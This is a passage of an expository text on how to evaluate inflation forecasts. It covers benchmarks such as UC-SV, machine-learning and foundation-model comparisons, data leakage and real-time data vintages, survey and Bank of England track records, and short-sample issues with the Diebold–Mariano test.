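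Forecasts based only on past inflation almost never beat UC-SV. Only four of their 82 results for the CPI have a ratio below 1.00, and the lowest is 0.95. All four come from models whose coefficients Stock and Watson took from earlier studies instead of estimating them at each date. Two are for the 1960s and two for 1985–92. One of these models uses a weight of 0.65 that Stock and Watson had estimated on 1984–2004 data, so its good score for 1985–92 partly reflects hindsight.

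The average of all the activity-based forecasts of CPI inflation was more accurate than UC-SV until 1992 and less accurate afterwards. Its RMSE relative to UC-SV was 0.86 in 1977–84, 0.96 in 1985–92, 1.11 in 1993–2000 and 1.30 in 2001–07. In 1993–2000, only the forecast based on the change in housing permits was more accurate than UC-SV for the CPI, with a ratio of 0.97. Its ratio rose to 1.67 in 2001–07, when no other procedure was more accurate than UC-SV. For core CPI, the recursive unemployment forecast had a ratio of 0.83 in 1985–92 and 1.92 in 1993–2000. The second ratio amounts to a gap of only about 0.3 points, because UC-SV's RMSE in those years was 0.31 points and the unemployment forecast's was about 0.6.

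To find out when these gains occurred, Stock and Watson calculated each model's RMSE over a moving 15-quarter window. The triangle model and the unemployment regression did relatively well in the early 1980s, the early 1990s and around 1999, and relatively badly around 1985 and in the mid-1990s. Other activity measures tended to do well at the same times as unemployment. Whether a forecast used an activity measure or only past inflation therefore mattered more than which activity measure it used.

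This pattern also helps explain why earlier papers disagreed, since their evaluation samples contained different mixes of good and bad episodes. But 15 quarters contain fewer than four non-overlapping four-quarter spans, so one or two large errors can produce an episode.

A forecaster could benefit from these episodes only by recognizing them at the time. Stock and Watson tried using whichever of UC-SV and the triangle model had been more accurate over the previous four quarters. For the CPI this gave ratios of 1.02, 1.05 and 1.01 in the three periods from 1985 onwards, slightly worse than using UC-SV throughout. Averaging forecasts didn't help after 1992 either, because most of the forecasts in the average were worse than UC-SV.

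The comparison has two weaknesses. UC-SV's preset number reflects later data, which may make the benchmark a little too strong. Each period also contains only 25 to 36 forecasts, equivalent to six to nine without overlap, so ratios close to 1 are weak evidence of which forecast is better. The persistent failure after 1992 is more convincing than any single ratio, although all the procedures were tested on the same few years.

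### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison mainly requires testing the models on the same data set. The models also need the same target, quarters and information, and equal effort in tuning.

Every model should forecast the same price index over the same horizon, with inflation defined in the same way. Otherwise an easier target can make a model look better. *Forecasting Inflation With the Hedged Random Forest* (Beck and Wolf, 2025) forecasts inflation over twelve months, as central banks usually measure it. The RMSE of its US CPI forecasts was about 0.3 points one month ahead, when eleven of the twelve months are already known, and about 1.8 points twelve months ahead.

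How a model builds its forecast can also matter. The one-month RMSE of 0.3 comes from forecasting the next month's price change and adding it to the known changes. When Beck and Wolf used the same method to predict the twelve-month rate directly, the one-month RMSE rose to 0.8, probably because the model had to learn from the data what could be calculated with simple arithmetic. At twelve months, when none of the monthly changes are known, the direct forecast was slightly better.

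A fair ranking of two models uses only the quarters for which both have forecasts. A model that forecasts only in calm years will have a low RMSE whether or not it is a good model. This can happen by accident when some data series start later than others. In Stock and Watson's CPI results, capacity utilization has no score before 1985 because the series is too short. Its average RMSE over all available quarters would leave out the volatile 1970s, while unemployment's would include them.

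Models should be compared using the same information. No model, including the benchmark, should use data from after the forecast date. All models should use data as they stood at the time, or at least the same revised data. Models often differ in both method and predictors, so it can be hard to tell why one forecasts better. If a machine-learning model with a hundred data series beats an autoregression, the gain could come from the method or from the additional data. A linear regression on the same hundred series, with some protection against overfitting, would help to separate the two.

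A fair comparison gives each model the same tuning effort. Most machine-learning methods have settings to choose, such as how strongly to penalize large coefficients. If the researcher tries many settings for a new model and accepts the default for the old one, the new model may win because of the extra tuning. Wright reported results for five values of the setting that controls how far his Bayesian weights can move from equal weights. After seeing the results, he judged that two of the middle values were perhaps best. His autoregression had no comparable setting. He suggested that a forecaster could remove the hindsight by choosing the value at each date based on how each had performed up to then.

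When researchers publish the settings they tried, readers can see whether one model got a much wider search than another. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a study of the failure to forecast the 2021 inflation surge, lists them for each model. Lasso and ridge regression, two linear methods that shrink coefficients towards zero, each have 500 possible penalties. The elastic net, which mixes the two, has 5,500 combinations, while the random forest has six. These numbers don't directly measure effort, since 500 closely spaced penalties may produce nearly the same forecasts.

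### Random forests

Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2021) make the best-known claim for machine learning in inflation forecasting. In *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, they found that machine-learning models with many predictors were systematically more accurate than the benchmarks for US inflation, and that the random forest "dominates all other models".

A random forest averages the forecasts of hundreds of decision trees, each built from a random part of the data and predictors. Each tree divides past months into groups, such as months with high unemployment and falling oil prices. It then finds the group that matches current conditions and forecasts the average inflation that followed those months. Unlike a linear regression, the forest can let unemployment matter only when unemployment is high. Medeiros and colleagues attribute the forest's success partly to such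 nonlinear relationships and partly to how it selects variables.

Their backtest meets several of the conditions. As Beck and Wolf describe it, the forecasts start in January 1990 and come from a rolling window of 360 months. The models include the random walk, linear methods such as lasso and ridge regression, factor models and several ways of averaging forecasts. All of them forecast the same target over the same months. The linear methods are the most informative competitors because they can also use many predictors. The forest's advantage over them is better evidence for the method than its advantage over the random walk, which uses only past inflation.

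Medeiros and colleagues forecast monthly changes in prices, so their figures are not directly comparable with Stock and Watson's for four-quarter inflation. A random walk for a monthly rate may also be easy to beat if it carries forward a single month's noisy figure. Medeiros and colleagues had already reported the result in a 2019 version of the paper, so their forecasts end before the pandemic.

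The finding conflicts with earlier work on nonlinear models. Stock and Watson's 2008 survey concluded that such models had negligible or negative benefits for forecasting inflation. In one study it covered, Marcellino tried 28 nonlinear models on US inflation and found little or no improvement. But his models used only past inflation, so they couldn't capture the kind of relationship among many predictors that a forest can.

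Beck and Wolf extended the test to December 2023, with twelve-month inflation as the target. They used the same rolling window and 464 predictors built from 111 monthly series and their recent values. Their "hedged" forest replaces the simple average with weights estimated from the trees' past errors, giving recent errors more influence. Some weights can be negative, which matters when inflation rises quickly, because an ordinary forest averages past outcomes and cannot forecast above the highest one in its estimation window.

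The hedged random forest was consistently more accurate than the ordinary one for six price indexes, four American and two Swiss. The comparison is careful, but it doesn't show how much better either forest is than a strong simple forecast.

### Machine learning against stronger benchmarks

The gains have usually been smaller when researchers have used stronger benchmarks. The literature review in *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Almosova and Andresen forecast monthly US CPI inflation with a neural network designed for sequences of data. The network was slightly more accurate than an autoregression but only about as accurate as a seasonal ARIMA model, which forecasts from past inflation and allows for regular patterns within the year.

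Professional forecasters are an even harder test. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) compares models' one-quarter-ahead forecasts with those from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll. Before the pandemic, most statistical and machine-learning models did not meaningfully improve on the survey, and only one neural network came close to matching it on average. After 2021, nearly all the forecasts got worse, including the survey's. A model based on decision trees then performed about as well as the survey, and random forests were also competitive. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because survey respondents can use news that isn't in a model's data.

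Results from other countries do not settle the matter. In *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (2025), the random forest had the best average rank for forecasting Indian consumer price inflation, 1.33, compared with 3.42 for lasso and 4.83 for the random walk. But the target is different, and ranks don't show how large the differences in accuracy were.

*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) found that the recent inflation surge also changed which kind of model did better. It compares a machine-learning forecast based on individual prices with a seasonal ARIMA forecast, both twelve months ahead. Before 2020 the seasonal ARIMA forecast was clearly better, especially in 2018–19. Neither method predicted the rise in inflation in 2021–22. The microdata forecast did better in 2023–24, when it predicted a gradual fall in inflation while the seasonal ARIMA forecast expected inflation to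 stay high. At the end of the sample, as inflation became less volatile, the seasonal ARIMA forecast started to do better again. A backtest would therefore have favoured the seasonal ARIMA forecast if it ended in 2019 but the microdata forecast if it began in 2020.

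## Real-time evidence: using only what was known at the time

A backtest simulates forecasts made in the past, but information from after the forecast date can leak into them. Agencies may have revised the statistics since then. The economist may have designed the forecast knowing the outcome. The newest models may have been trained on data from the quarters they are used to forecast. All three problems tend to make a model look more accurate than it would have been at the time. Economists can mostly avoid them by using archived data as it stood at the forecast date, or by scoring forecasts that people wrote down in advance.

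### Revised data

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of GDP and the GDP deflator about a month after a quarter ends. It revises the figures a month later and many times after that. A *data vintage* is a series as it stood on a given date. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia archives vintages of the main US series, so an economist can look up the 1993 figures that were available to a forecaster in early 1994.

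Data revisions change both a model's inputs and the outcomes used to score its forecasts.

How much data revisions distort a backtest depends on the model's inputs. The unemployment rate barely changes after publication, so using today's figures makes a backtest only slightly less realistic. The output gap changes much more, partly because it depends on an estimate of trend output, which later quarters can alter even if the GDP figures stay the same. Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2007), in *Do macro variables, asset markets, or surveys forecast inflation better?*, describe two studies that disagree about how much revised activity data improve an inflation model's apparent accuracy. Orphanides and van Norden (2003) found that forecasts were much worse with the data available at the time, while Bernanke and Boivin (2003) found them only slightly worse. Using revised data favours the model, so it can't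 explain why Phillips curves failed to beat simple forecasts after 1984, but it does cast doubt on some of their successes, especially those of models with output gaps.

The economist has to decide which data vintage to treat as the true outcome. Stark (2010), in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, measured how much this decision matters. The Philadelphia Fed has run the survey since 1990. Respondents reply around the middle of each quarter, after the first estimate for the previous quarter comes out, and forecast the current quarter and the next four.

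Stark scored the forecasts for 1985–2007 against five versions of each outcome, from the first release to the figures published in 2010. He compared them with a benchmark autoregression, which he re-estimated every quarter on the previous 60 quarters, using the data vintage that respondents had at the time. The table gives the results for forecasts of the current quarter. Inflation is the quarterly change in the GDP price index at an annual rate.

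| Version of the outcome | Output growth: RMSE | Output growth: relative to autoregression | Inflation: RMSE | Inflation: relative to autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 1.40 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| One quarter later | 1.68 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Five quarters later | 1.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Nine quarters later | 1.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Published in 2010 | 1.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

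For output growth, the same forecasts have an RMSE 37 percent higher against the 2010 figures than against the first release. One plausible reason is that the first estimate relies heavily on monthly indicators that the survey respondents could also see. The survey's forecasts of consumer spending, however, generally look more accurate against later data.

For inflation, the choice of vintage hardly matters. Across vintages, the current-quarter RMSE stays between 0.83 and 0.86, and the four-quarter-ahead RMSE between 1.08 and 1.20. Data revisions therefore affect backtests of inflation forecasts less than they affect backtests of growth forecasts.

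Relative accuracy also depends less on the data version than the RMSE does. The survey beat the autoregression for current-quarter output growth whichever version Stark used, although its advantage shrank from 19 percent to 9 percent. A change of that size can still alter a paper's conclusion, since a test of equal accuracy gives a p-value of 0.02 with the first release and 0.17 with the 2010 figures.

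In *ForeComp*, a paper introducing a software package for comparing forecasts, Shin and Schor (2026) recalculated the output growth results sixteen years later. Their relative RMSEs match the originals almost to the third decimal place for the four versions with a fixed delay, but differ slightly for the latest data because the agency kept revising the figures after 2010. A backtest that uses "the latest data" as the truth can't be repeated exactly a few years later unless the economist saves the data. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* makes such checks easy because it includes the survey forecasts, the benchmark forecasts and all five versions of each outcome.

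Economists have not agreed on which version of the data to test forecasts against. An early release measures what forecasters were trying to predict and what policymakers reacted to. A late one includes more source data, so it is probably closer to what happened, but it may also reflect new definitions. The survey asked about gross national product until 1992 and gross domestic product afterwards. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) uses figures published three years after the quarter, because they give a more definitive picture of the economy. The Bank's forecasts of GDP growth and the labour market look better against first releases, as the American growth forecasts do. The choice doesn't matter for British consumer price inflation, because the official figures don't change after publication.

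### Choices made in hindsight

An economist can use the right data vintage at every date and still build hindsight into the forecast. The constant 2 percent forecast for US core PCE inflation is a clear example. In *Are inflation targets good inflation forecasts?*, Diron and Mojon (2008) reported that its RMSE eight quarters ahead was 0.38 points over 1995–2007, compared with 0.45 for a random walk and 0.87 for an autoregression in levels.

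The constant forecast beat the random walk only because the constant was 2 percent and not 1.5. Diron and Mojon took the 2 percent figure from observers who had inferred the Fed's apparent target from its behaviour and statements. Other observers thought the Fed had a "comfort zone" of 1 to 2 percent, so they also tested its midpoint, 1.5 percent. Eight quarters ahead, the 1.5 percent forecast missed by 0.49 points on average, compared with 0.32 for the 2 percent forecast and 0.38 for the random walk. (The paper gives the 1.5 percent forecast an RMSE of 0.40, which must be a mistake, because an RMSE can't be smaller than the average absolute error.)

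A forecaster in 1995 who wanted a constant forecast would probably have based it on recent inflation. The average of the previous five years' inflation, updated every quarter, had an average error of 0.74 percentage points eight quarters ahead, more than twice that of the 2 percent forecast. Inflation had been higher in the early 1990s, and the average took years to come down.

Diron and Mojon called their American results "purely illustrative". Their main test covered the euro area and seven countries whose central banks had announced inflation targets. It meets the real-time standard because anyone could have used the announced target as a forecast at the time. They scored forecasts starting two years after each announcement. Eight quarters ahead, the target was more accurate than the random walk and every autoregression they tried in every economy except the United Kingdom. Four quarters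 ahead, it had the lowest RMSE only in Canada, Norway and Switzerland. Two years ahead, it was also at least as accurate as the average professional forecast in all five economies for which they had one.

Even that test used some hindsight. For the euro area they used 1.9 percent from 2001, a choice they admitted was somewhat arbitrary, although the European Central Bank only clarified in 2003 that it wanted inflation below but close to 2 percent. The evaluation sample also ended in 2007, after more than a decade of stable inflation, when a constant forecast was bound to do well. When British inflation peaked at 11.1 percent in late 2022, a forecast equal to the 2 percent target missed by about 9 points.

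The Federal Reserve adopted an official 2 percent inflation target in January 2012. From that date, a constant forecast of 2 percent for US inflation is a fair competitor in a backtest, because the number was publicly known at the time.

### Models that have already seen the future

Time-series foundation models have created a new way for later data to get into a backtest. Developers train these neural networks once, on a huge collection of data series from many fields, and then apply them to new series without further training. One such model, TimesFM, has 200 million parameters and was trained on about 100 billion observations.

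Suppose an economist gives such a model US inflation up to the end of 2007 and asks for a forecast of 2008. If the model's training data ran to 2023, its parameters already reflect the financial crisis and what it did to prices, and ending the input in 2007 doesn't remove that information. This is the same mistake as estimating an autoregression on data up to 2023 and then using it to "forecast" 2008. It is worse with a neural network, which has enough parameters to memorize particular episodes.

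One form of this contamination is direct leakage, in which the same data appear in both training and testing. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 published models and found 401 datasets, only 6 percent of which had never been used to train any model. Checking for overlap is hard because people rename, rescale and resample datasets as they pass them on. In documented cases, leakage improved test scores by more than 50 percent.

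Indirect leakage occurs when the training data contain a different series from the period being forecast. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the German stock index through the crash of 2020. When it forecasts the American index for the same months, it can reproduce the crash without any American prices in its training data. Inflation forecasts are vulnerable to the same problem, because the surge of 2021–22 hit most rich countries at once. A model trained on British and German consumer prices for those years would have an advantage in forecasting American ones, even if its developers had removed every American series.

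#### How MACROCAST avoids contamination

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, built a foundation model that a forecaster could, in principle, have used at each date in the past. With about one million parameters, it is small enough to retrain for every date in the backtest. Chronos-2, which they consider the strongest existing model of this kind, has 120 million.

They first trained it only on artificial data. A computer generated about ten million series with features such as trends, cycles, sudden steps, spikes and a tendency to drift back to an average. In each training step, the program cut a series at a random point, had the network forecast the rest, and adjusted the parameters to reduce the error. This took about a day on one graphics processor. Because the data were artificial, the network could not have learned at this stage what happened in any actual year.

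Training a network this way gives it no information specific to economies. To add that information, Carriero and colleagues repeated the following procedure for each month from August 1999 to December 2024.

1. Load that month's vintage of FRED-MD, a Federal Reserve database of more than 100 monthly US series, exactly as it stood at the time.
2. Estimate several standard models on the vintage: autoregressions, vector autoregressions (in which each series depends on the past of the others) and a model that summarizes all the series in a few common factors.
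3. Use these models to simulate artificial economic histories, each 400 months long, and add others made by cutting the vintage into blocks and joining them in random order. This gives 2,100 histories.
4. Starting from the parameters learned on artificial data, train the network further on random pieces of these histories. This takes about nine minutes.
5. Forecast every series up to twelve months ahead.

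The second stage limits a neural network to information available at the time, as recursive estimation does for a regression. The simulated histories contain only what the estimation models could learn from data a forecaster had then, so no information from later years or data revisions leaks in.

A little hindsight remains. Carriero and colleagues acknowledge that they took their treatment of each series from earlier work that used the full revised sample. They also excluded forecasts for January to June 2020 from the scores, which a forecaster in 2019 would not have known to do. The people who designed the artificial series knew that economies suffer sudden breaks, but forecasters in 1999 knew that too.

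#### What MACROCAST found

The table gives each model's median relative RMSE across 123 series, with an AR(1) as the benchmark. The outcome is the figure published about six months after the month being forecast.

| Horizon | MACROCAST | Chronos-2 | Bayesian vector autoregression | Factor model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.971 | 0.977 | 0.991 | 0.979 |
| 3 months | 0.987 | 0.993 | 1.017 | 1.004 |
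| 6 months | 0.992 | 0.992 | 1.013 | 1.005 |
| 12 months | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.029 | 1.007 |

MACROCAST beat the AR(1) for about 80 percent of the combinations of series and horizon, but the typical gain was only 3 percent one month ahead and half a percent a year ahead. Some series gained much more, such as payroll employment, whose RMSE one month ahead was 25 percent lower than the AR(1)'s.

For the 18 price series, the median relative RMSE one month ahead was 0.962 for MACROCAST and 0.953 for Chronos-2. From three months onwards, MACROCAST had the lowest median of the models, at about 0.998, but this was practically the same as the AR(1).

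These figures are weak evidence about the annual inflation forecasts that central banks use. The procedure removes the trend from each series before forecasting, so for consumer prices it forecasts the change in the monthly inflation rate. The comparison also leaves out the random-walk forecast of yearly inflation and UC-SV, which have been the hardest simple forecasts to beat. An AR(1) for changes in monthly inflation is probably much easier to beat.

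Carriero and colleagues tested the differences only against the AR(1). One month ahead, MACROCAST was the only model that improved significantly on the AR(1) for more than half of the 123 series, at the lenient 10 percent level. At three months and beyond, no model did. They did not test MACROCAST against Chronos-2, so the gap between 0.971 and 0.977 in the table might be chance. Even with about 300 monthly forecast dates, the test is inconclusive for most series at most horizons.

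Chronos-2 may have been trained on some of the test period and MACROCAST could not have been, yet the two had almost the same median accuracy. Either the contamination was small or it helped little with the typical series. The exception was housing, where the median relative RMSE at twelve months ahead was 0.762 for Chronos-2 and 0.921 for MACROCAST. Chronos-2 may be better at forecasting long housing cycles, but memorizing the American housing bust would produce the same result. Carriero and colleagues allow that Chronos-2's larger training collection may explain part of the advantage.

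### Claims for other pretrained models

Several other studies report that pretrained models forecast the economy well. Carriero and colleagues summarize the main ones and point out that none rules out both later data and revised data.

Guerron-Quintana and colleagues (2026) found that Chronos-2 was more accurate on average than a Bayesian vector autoregression, with its largest advantage in crises. They attribute this to structural breaks, which make linear models unreliable. But contamination would also help most in crises, because these episodes are the hardest to predict from a series' past and the most distinctive in the training data. MACROCAST offers some support for the structural-break explanation, because its gains were also largest around the 2001 recession and the financial crisis of 2008–09, and it could not have been trained on either episode before forecasting it.

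The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, built its BISTRO model by further training an existing network on its own macroeconomic database. BISTRO correctly indicated that the inflation surge of 2021 would persist, which most forecasters at the time got wrong. Whether this counts as a forecast depends on when the training data end, for both the original network and the BIS database. If either includes 2022, the result is little evidence that BISTRO can forecast inflation.

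Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2024) found that a language model's inflation forecasts had a lower MSE than the Survey of Professional Forecasters at most horizons. The danger of contamination is even greater here, because the model's training text may include later reports of what inflation turned out to be. Instructing the model to answer as if it were an earlier date doesn't remove anything from its parameters. The survey's respondents didn't have that information, so the comparison may be unfair to them.

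The clean test for these models is to forecast months that came after their training. For Chronos-2, released in 2025, that leaves little more than a year of data by the end of 2026, enough for about one twelve-month forecast.

### Forecasts that people wrote down at the time

A forecast published in 1995 can't use data from 1996. Researchers who test past forecasts from surveys and central bank archives therefore don't have to reconstruct what forecasters knew at the time.

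Ang and colleagues made the most complete early comparison that included surveys. They forecast annual US inflation with time-series models that use only past inflation, with Phillips curves, with models of interest rates at different maturities, and with three surveys. The surveys were the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the twice-yearly Livingston survey of economists, and the Michigan survey of consumers. They scored the forecasts separately for the periods after 1985 and after 1995.

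The surveys were more accurate than all the models. Even consumers' forecasts were only slightly less accurate than professionals'. Combining the surveys with model forecasts generally did not improve on the surveys alone, and when the weights were estimated from the data, the surveys received the most weight.

As Ang and colleagues acknowledge, the revised activity data in this test gave the Phillips curve models an advantage over the surveys. The surveys still forecast inflation more accurately, which strengthens the result. The evaluation samples are short, however, with only about 17 years of inflation outcomes after 1985 and seven after 1995.

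The surveys also made systematic mistakes that were hard to correct. When Ang and colleagues adjusted the median forecasts for past bias, the forecasts got worse. Croushore (2010) offers an explanation in *An Evaluation of Inflation Forecasts from Surveys Using Real-Time Data*. He found several episodes in which forecasters kept missing in the same direction, but these were so short that they were nearly over by the time anyone could have identified them. Forecasters at the time therefore could not have used the bias that is visible in the full record.

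Part of the surveys' advantage comes from fresher information, as Stark showed for unemployment. For the current quarter, the survey's RMSE was 40 percent below that of an autoregression that used only quarterly data. The advantage fell to 15 percent when the autoregression also used the unemployment rate for the quarter's first month, which respondents could see before they replied.

For inflation, the survey's advantage over a no-change forecast also shrinks as the horizon grows. Using first releases as the outcome, Stark found that the survey's RMSE was 25 percent lower than the no-change forecast's in the current quarter, 1 percent higher three quarters ahead and 6 percent lower four quarters ahead. The survey beat the autoregression by 11 to 21 percent at every horizon. The Federal Reserve staff's forecasts, also made in real time, did not beat a random walk a year ahead in Atkeson and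 Ohanian's study.

#### The Bank of England's record

In January 2026 the Bank of England published the first in a planned series of reports on its own forecasting. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, had recommended such regular evaluation in a 2024 review of the Bank's forecasts. The report covers 43 quarterly forecasts, from February 2015 to August 2025. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) describes the report's methods, and the Bank has published the code and data.

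The RMSE of the one-year-ahead inflation forecasts rose from 0.6 points in 2015–19 to 3.7 points in 2022–25. Because the errors are squared, a typical miss in the second period counts as much as 38 in the first. Any average over the decade therefore mostly measures how a forecaster handled the inflation surge.

The Bank of England compared the accuracy of its forecasts with that of outside forecasts recorded at the time and of three models that staff re-estimated each quarter on the data then available. COMPASS is the Bank's main structural model, meaning it describes how households, firms and the central bank behave. The table gives each alternative's RMSE for consumer price inflation divided by the Bank's, so a figure above 1 means the Bank was more accurate.

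| Alternative | Current quarter | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPASS | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Autoregression | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Outside forecasters | – | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The Bank's forecasts were far better for the current quarter, when its staff could use monthly prices and other recent data. One year ahead, they were slightly better than most alternatives. At two and three years, a simple autoregression did as well as the Bank's whole forecasting process.

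Only COMPASS was more accurate than the Bank two and three years ahead, and it probably benefited from hindsight. Staff re-estimated the model at each date on the data of the time, but they used its latest version, which has a better treatment of energy prices that the Bank developed after the experience of recent years. Its 2021 forecasts therefore came from a model already designed for an energy shock. The autoregression may also have benefited from hindsight, though less, because staff chose its number of lags by how well it forecast.

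The Bank of England's forecasts are also conditional on interest rates and wholesale energy prices following the path that financial markets expect, even if policymakers expect something else. Inflation peaked more than 8 percentage points above the Bank's mid-2021 forecasts. The Bank estimates that later rises in energy prices account for about half of that miss, and other global factors for most of the rest. These shocks do not fully explain why inflation then fell so slowly, and the Bank's medium-term forecasts after 2022 were repeatedly too low.

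### What a track record cannot show

Recorded forecasts avoid hindsight, but there are few of them. The Bank's decade contains about ten one-year forecasts that don't overlap, and only two or three of those fall in the surge. An economist can try to enlarge the sample by testing a model on data from the 1970s, but can't find out what the same forecasters would have predicted then.

The method behind a recorded forecast is also largely unknown. Survey respondents may use a regression, a large model, a colleague's opinion or a guess, and they don't have to say which. The respondents change over the years. If the survey beats a Phillips curve, we can't tell from its record whether respondents ignored unemployment or used it more skilfully.

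A central bank documents its forecasting process better, but the process changes, so an old record mostly describes a method no longer in use. The Bank of England warns that some of its results may no longer represent its current forecasting ability, because staff have changed the models and the way policymakers use the forecasts.

An economist can get a clean record for a known method by publishing a model, leaving it unchanged and waiting for new data. The organizers of the M6 forecasting competition did something similar with financial assets, scoring entrants on prices from after they submitted their forecasts. This quickly produces a lot of data for daily prices, but only one independent result a year for forecasts of inflation a year ahead.

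## Theory: the Diebold–Mariano test in short samples

When two forecasting records contain only a few independent outcomes, one can have the lower RMSE by luck. Economists usually check for this with the Diebold–Mariano test, which compares the average difference in loss between two forecasts with the uncertainty of that average. Diebold and Mariano (1991) introduced the test in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, which a journal published in 1995. The test needs only the two lists of forecast errors, so it works for a survey or a central bank's judgement as well as for a regression. The errors can be biased and correlated, both over time and with each other, and the loss need not be the squared error.

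### The test statistic

Suppose two forecasters predict the same *P* quarters, with errors $e_{1,t}$ and $e_{2,t}$. With squared-error loss, the loss differential is

$$d_t = e_{1,t}^2 - e_{2,t}^2,$$

which is positive in quarters when forecast 1 missed by more. Its average over the evaluation sample, $\bar d$, is the MSE of forecast 1 minus the MSE of forecast 2.

The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to disprove, is that the two forecasts have equal expected loss:

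$$E[d_t] = 0.$$

Expected loss is the average that each forecast would approach if the comparison could run forever under the same conditions. Two forecasts with equal expected loss will almost always have different MSEs over any particular forty quarters. The test statistic measures whether the difference is larger than chance would usually produce:

$$DM = \sqrt{P}\,\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma}.$$

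Here $\hat\sigma$ is an estimate of the long-run standard deviation of the loss differential, and $\hat\sigma/\sqrt{P}$ is the standard error of $\bar d$. The statistic is the number of standard errors between $\bar d$ and zero. If the null hypothesis of equal accuracy is true and *P* is large, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution and falls outside ±1.96 about 5 percent of the time. An economist running a 5 percent test therefore rejects the null when the statistic is outside that range.

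In the four-quarter example from the first section, the differentials were 0.09, −0.44, 1.04 and −0.24, with an average of 0.1125 and a standard deviation of 0.57. The statistic is 2 × 0.1125 / 0.57, or about 0.4. Model B's RMSE was 6 percent lower, but the average differential was less than half a standard error from zero. Four quarters are far too few for the normal approximation, but the calculation is the same for longer samples.

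### Why overlapping forecasts need a different variance

That calculation used the ordinary standard deviation, which is correct only if the differentials are uncorrelated over time. Otherwise, the uncertainty of their average depends on the long-run variance,

$$\sigma^2 = \gamma_0 + 2(\gamma_1 + \gamma_2 + \gamma_3 + \dots),$$

where $\gamma_0$ is the ordinary variance and $\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differentials *j* quarters apart, or the *autocovariance* at lag *j*.

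Four-quarter forecasts made in successive quarters share three target quarters, so their errors are correlated. Suppose each error is the average of four quarterly surprises, which are normally distributed and independent from one quarter to the next. Errors one, two and three quarters apart then have correlations of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. Squaring the errors weakens these correlations to 0.56, 0.25 and 0.06 for the loss differentials. The long-run variance is therefore 1 + 2 × (0.56 + 0.25 + 0.06), or about 2.75 times the ordinary variance, and the standard error is 1.66 times as large. A statistic of 2.5 based on the ordinary variance would fall to 1.5. In this case, 40 forecasts contain about as much information as 15 independent ones.

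The errors are also correlated when the target is a single quarter's inflation, because one surprise can affect several quarters that have already been forecast.

Diebold and Mariano used the fact that if a forecast *h* quarters ahead makes the best use of available information, its errors are correlated only up to *h* − 1 quarters apart. Their original estimate therefore includes that many autocovariances and no more:

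$$\hat\sigma^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j.$$

For one-quarter-ahead forecasts, this is just the ordinary variance.

Real forecasts and benchmarks are often not that good. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, tested the Survey of Professional Forecasters against a random walk. For current-quarter unemployment over 2007–16, the original method gave a statistic of 2.83, strong evidence for the survey. But the loss differentials had a correlation of 0.67 one quarter apart and 0.30 two quarters apart, mainly because of the random walk. When unemployment rises for a year, a no-change forecast is too low every quarter, so its errors tend to have the same sign. When Coroneo and Iacone included these correlations, the estimated long-run variance was about 2.4 times the ordinary variance, and the statistic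 fell to 1.81.

### Estimating the long-run variance from few numbers

Including more autocovariances seems like the obvious solution. The usual estimate of the autocovariance at lag *j* is

$$\hat\gamma_j = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{t=1}^{P-j}(d_t-\bar d)(d_{t+j}-\bar d).$$

With 40 forecasts, the estimated autocovariance of loss differentials twelve quarters apart uses only 28 products, many of which share the same large errors. Autocovariance estimates like this one are noisy, and the long-run variance includes twice their sum.

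If an economist includes every autocovariance up to lag *P* − 1 at full weight, the estimated long-run variance is always exactly zero. The sum equals the square of the total deviation from the average, divided by *P*, and deviations from an average add up to zero. The estimate therefore has to leave out some autocovariances or reduce their weight, and the data provide little evidence about how many to include.

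Stopping the sum of autocovariances early can produce a negative variance estimate. In the four-quarter example, the ordinary variance is 0.323 and the autocovariance at lag 1 is −0.207. If the forecasts had been made two quarters ahead, the original method would have given 0.323 − 2 × 0.207 = −0.091. A negative number has no real square root, so the test statistic could not have been computed.

Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, used simulations to measure how often the long-run variance estimate is negative. For forecasts six quarters ahead, it was negative more than 40 percent of the time with 8 forecasts and about 20 percent of the time with 16, but rarely with 64. In simulations matched to a published study of euro-area inflation, negative estimates were very rare with 29 forecasts one year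 ahead. They occurred about 15 percent of the time with 25 forecasts two years ahead, and about a third of the time with 21 forecasts three years ahead.

Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so the economist automatically rejects equal accuracy. They expected negative estimates to be rare, but at long horizons in short samples this rule would treat a failed calculation as evidence that one forecast is better.

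### Corrections for short samples

The simplest correction keeps the original variance estimate and shrinks the statistic. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed

$$DM^* = DM \times \sqrt{\frac{P + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/P}{P}}.$$

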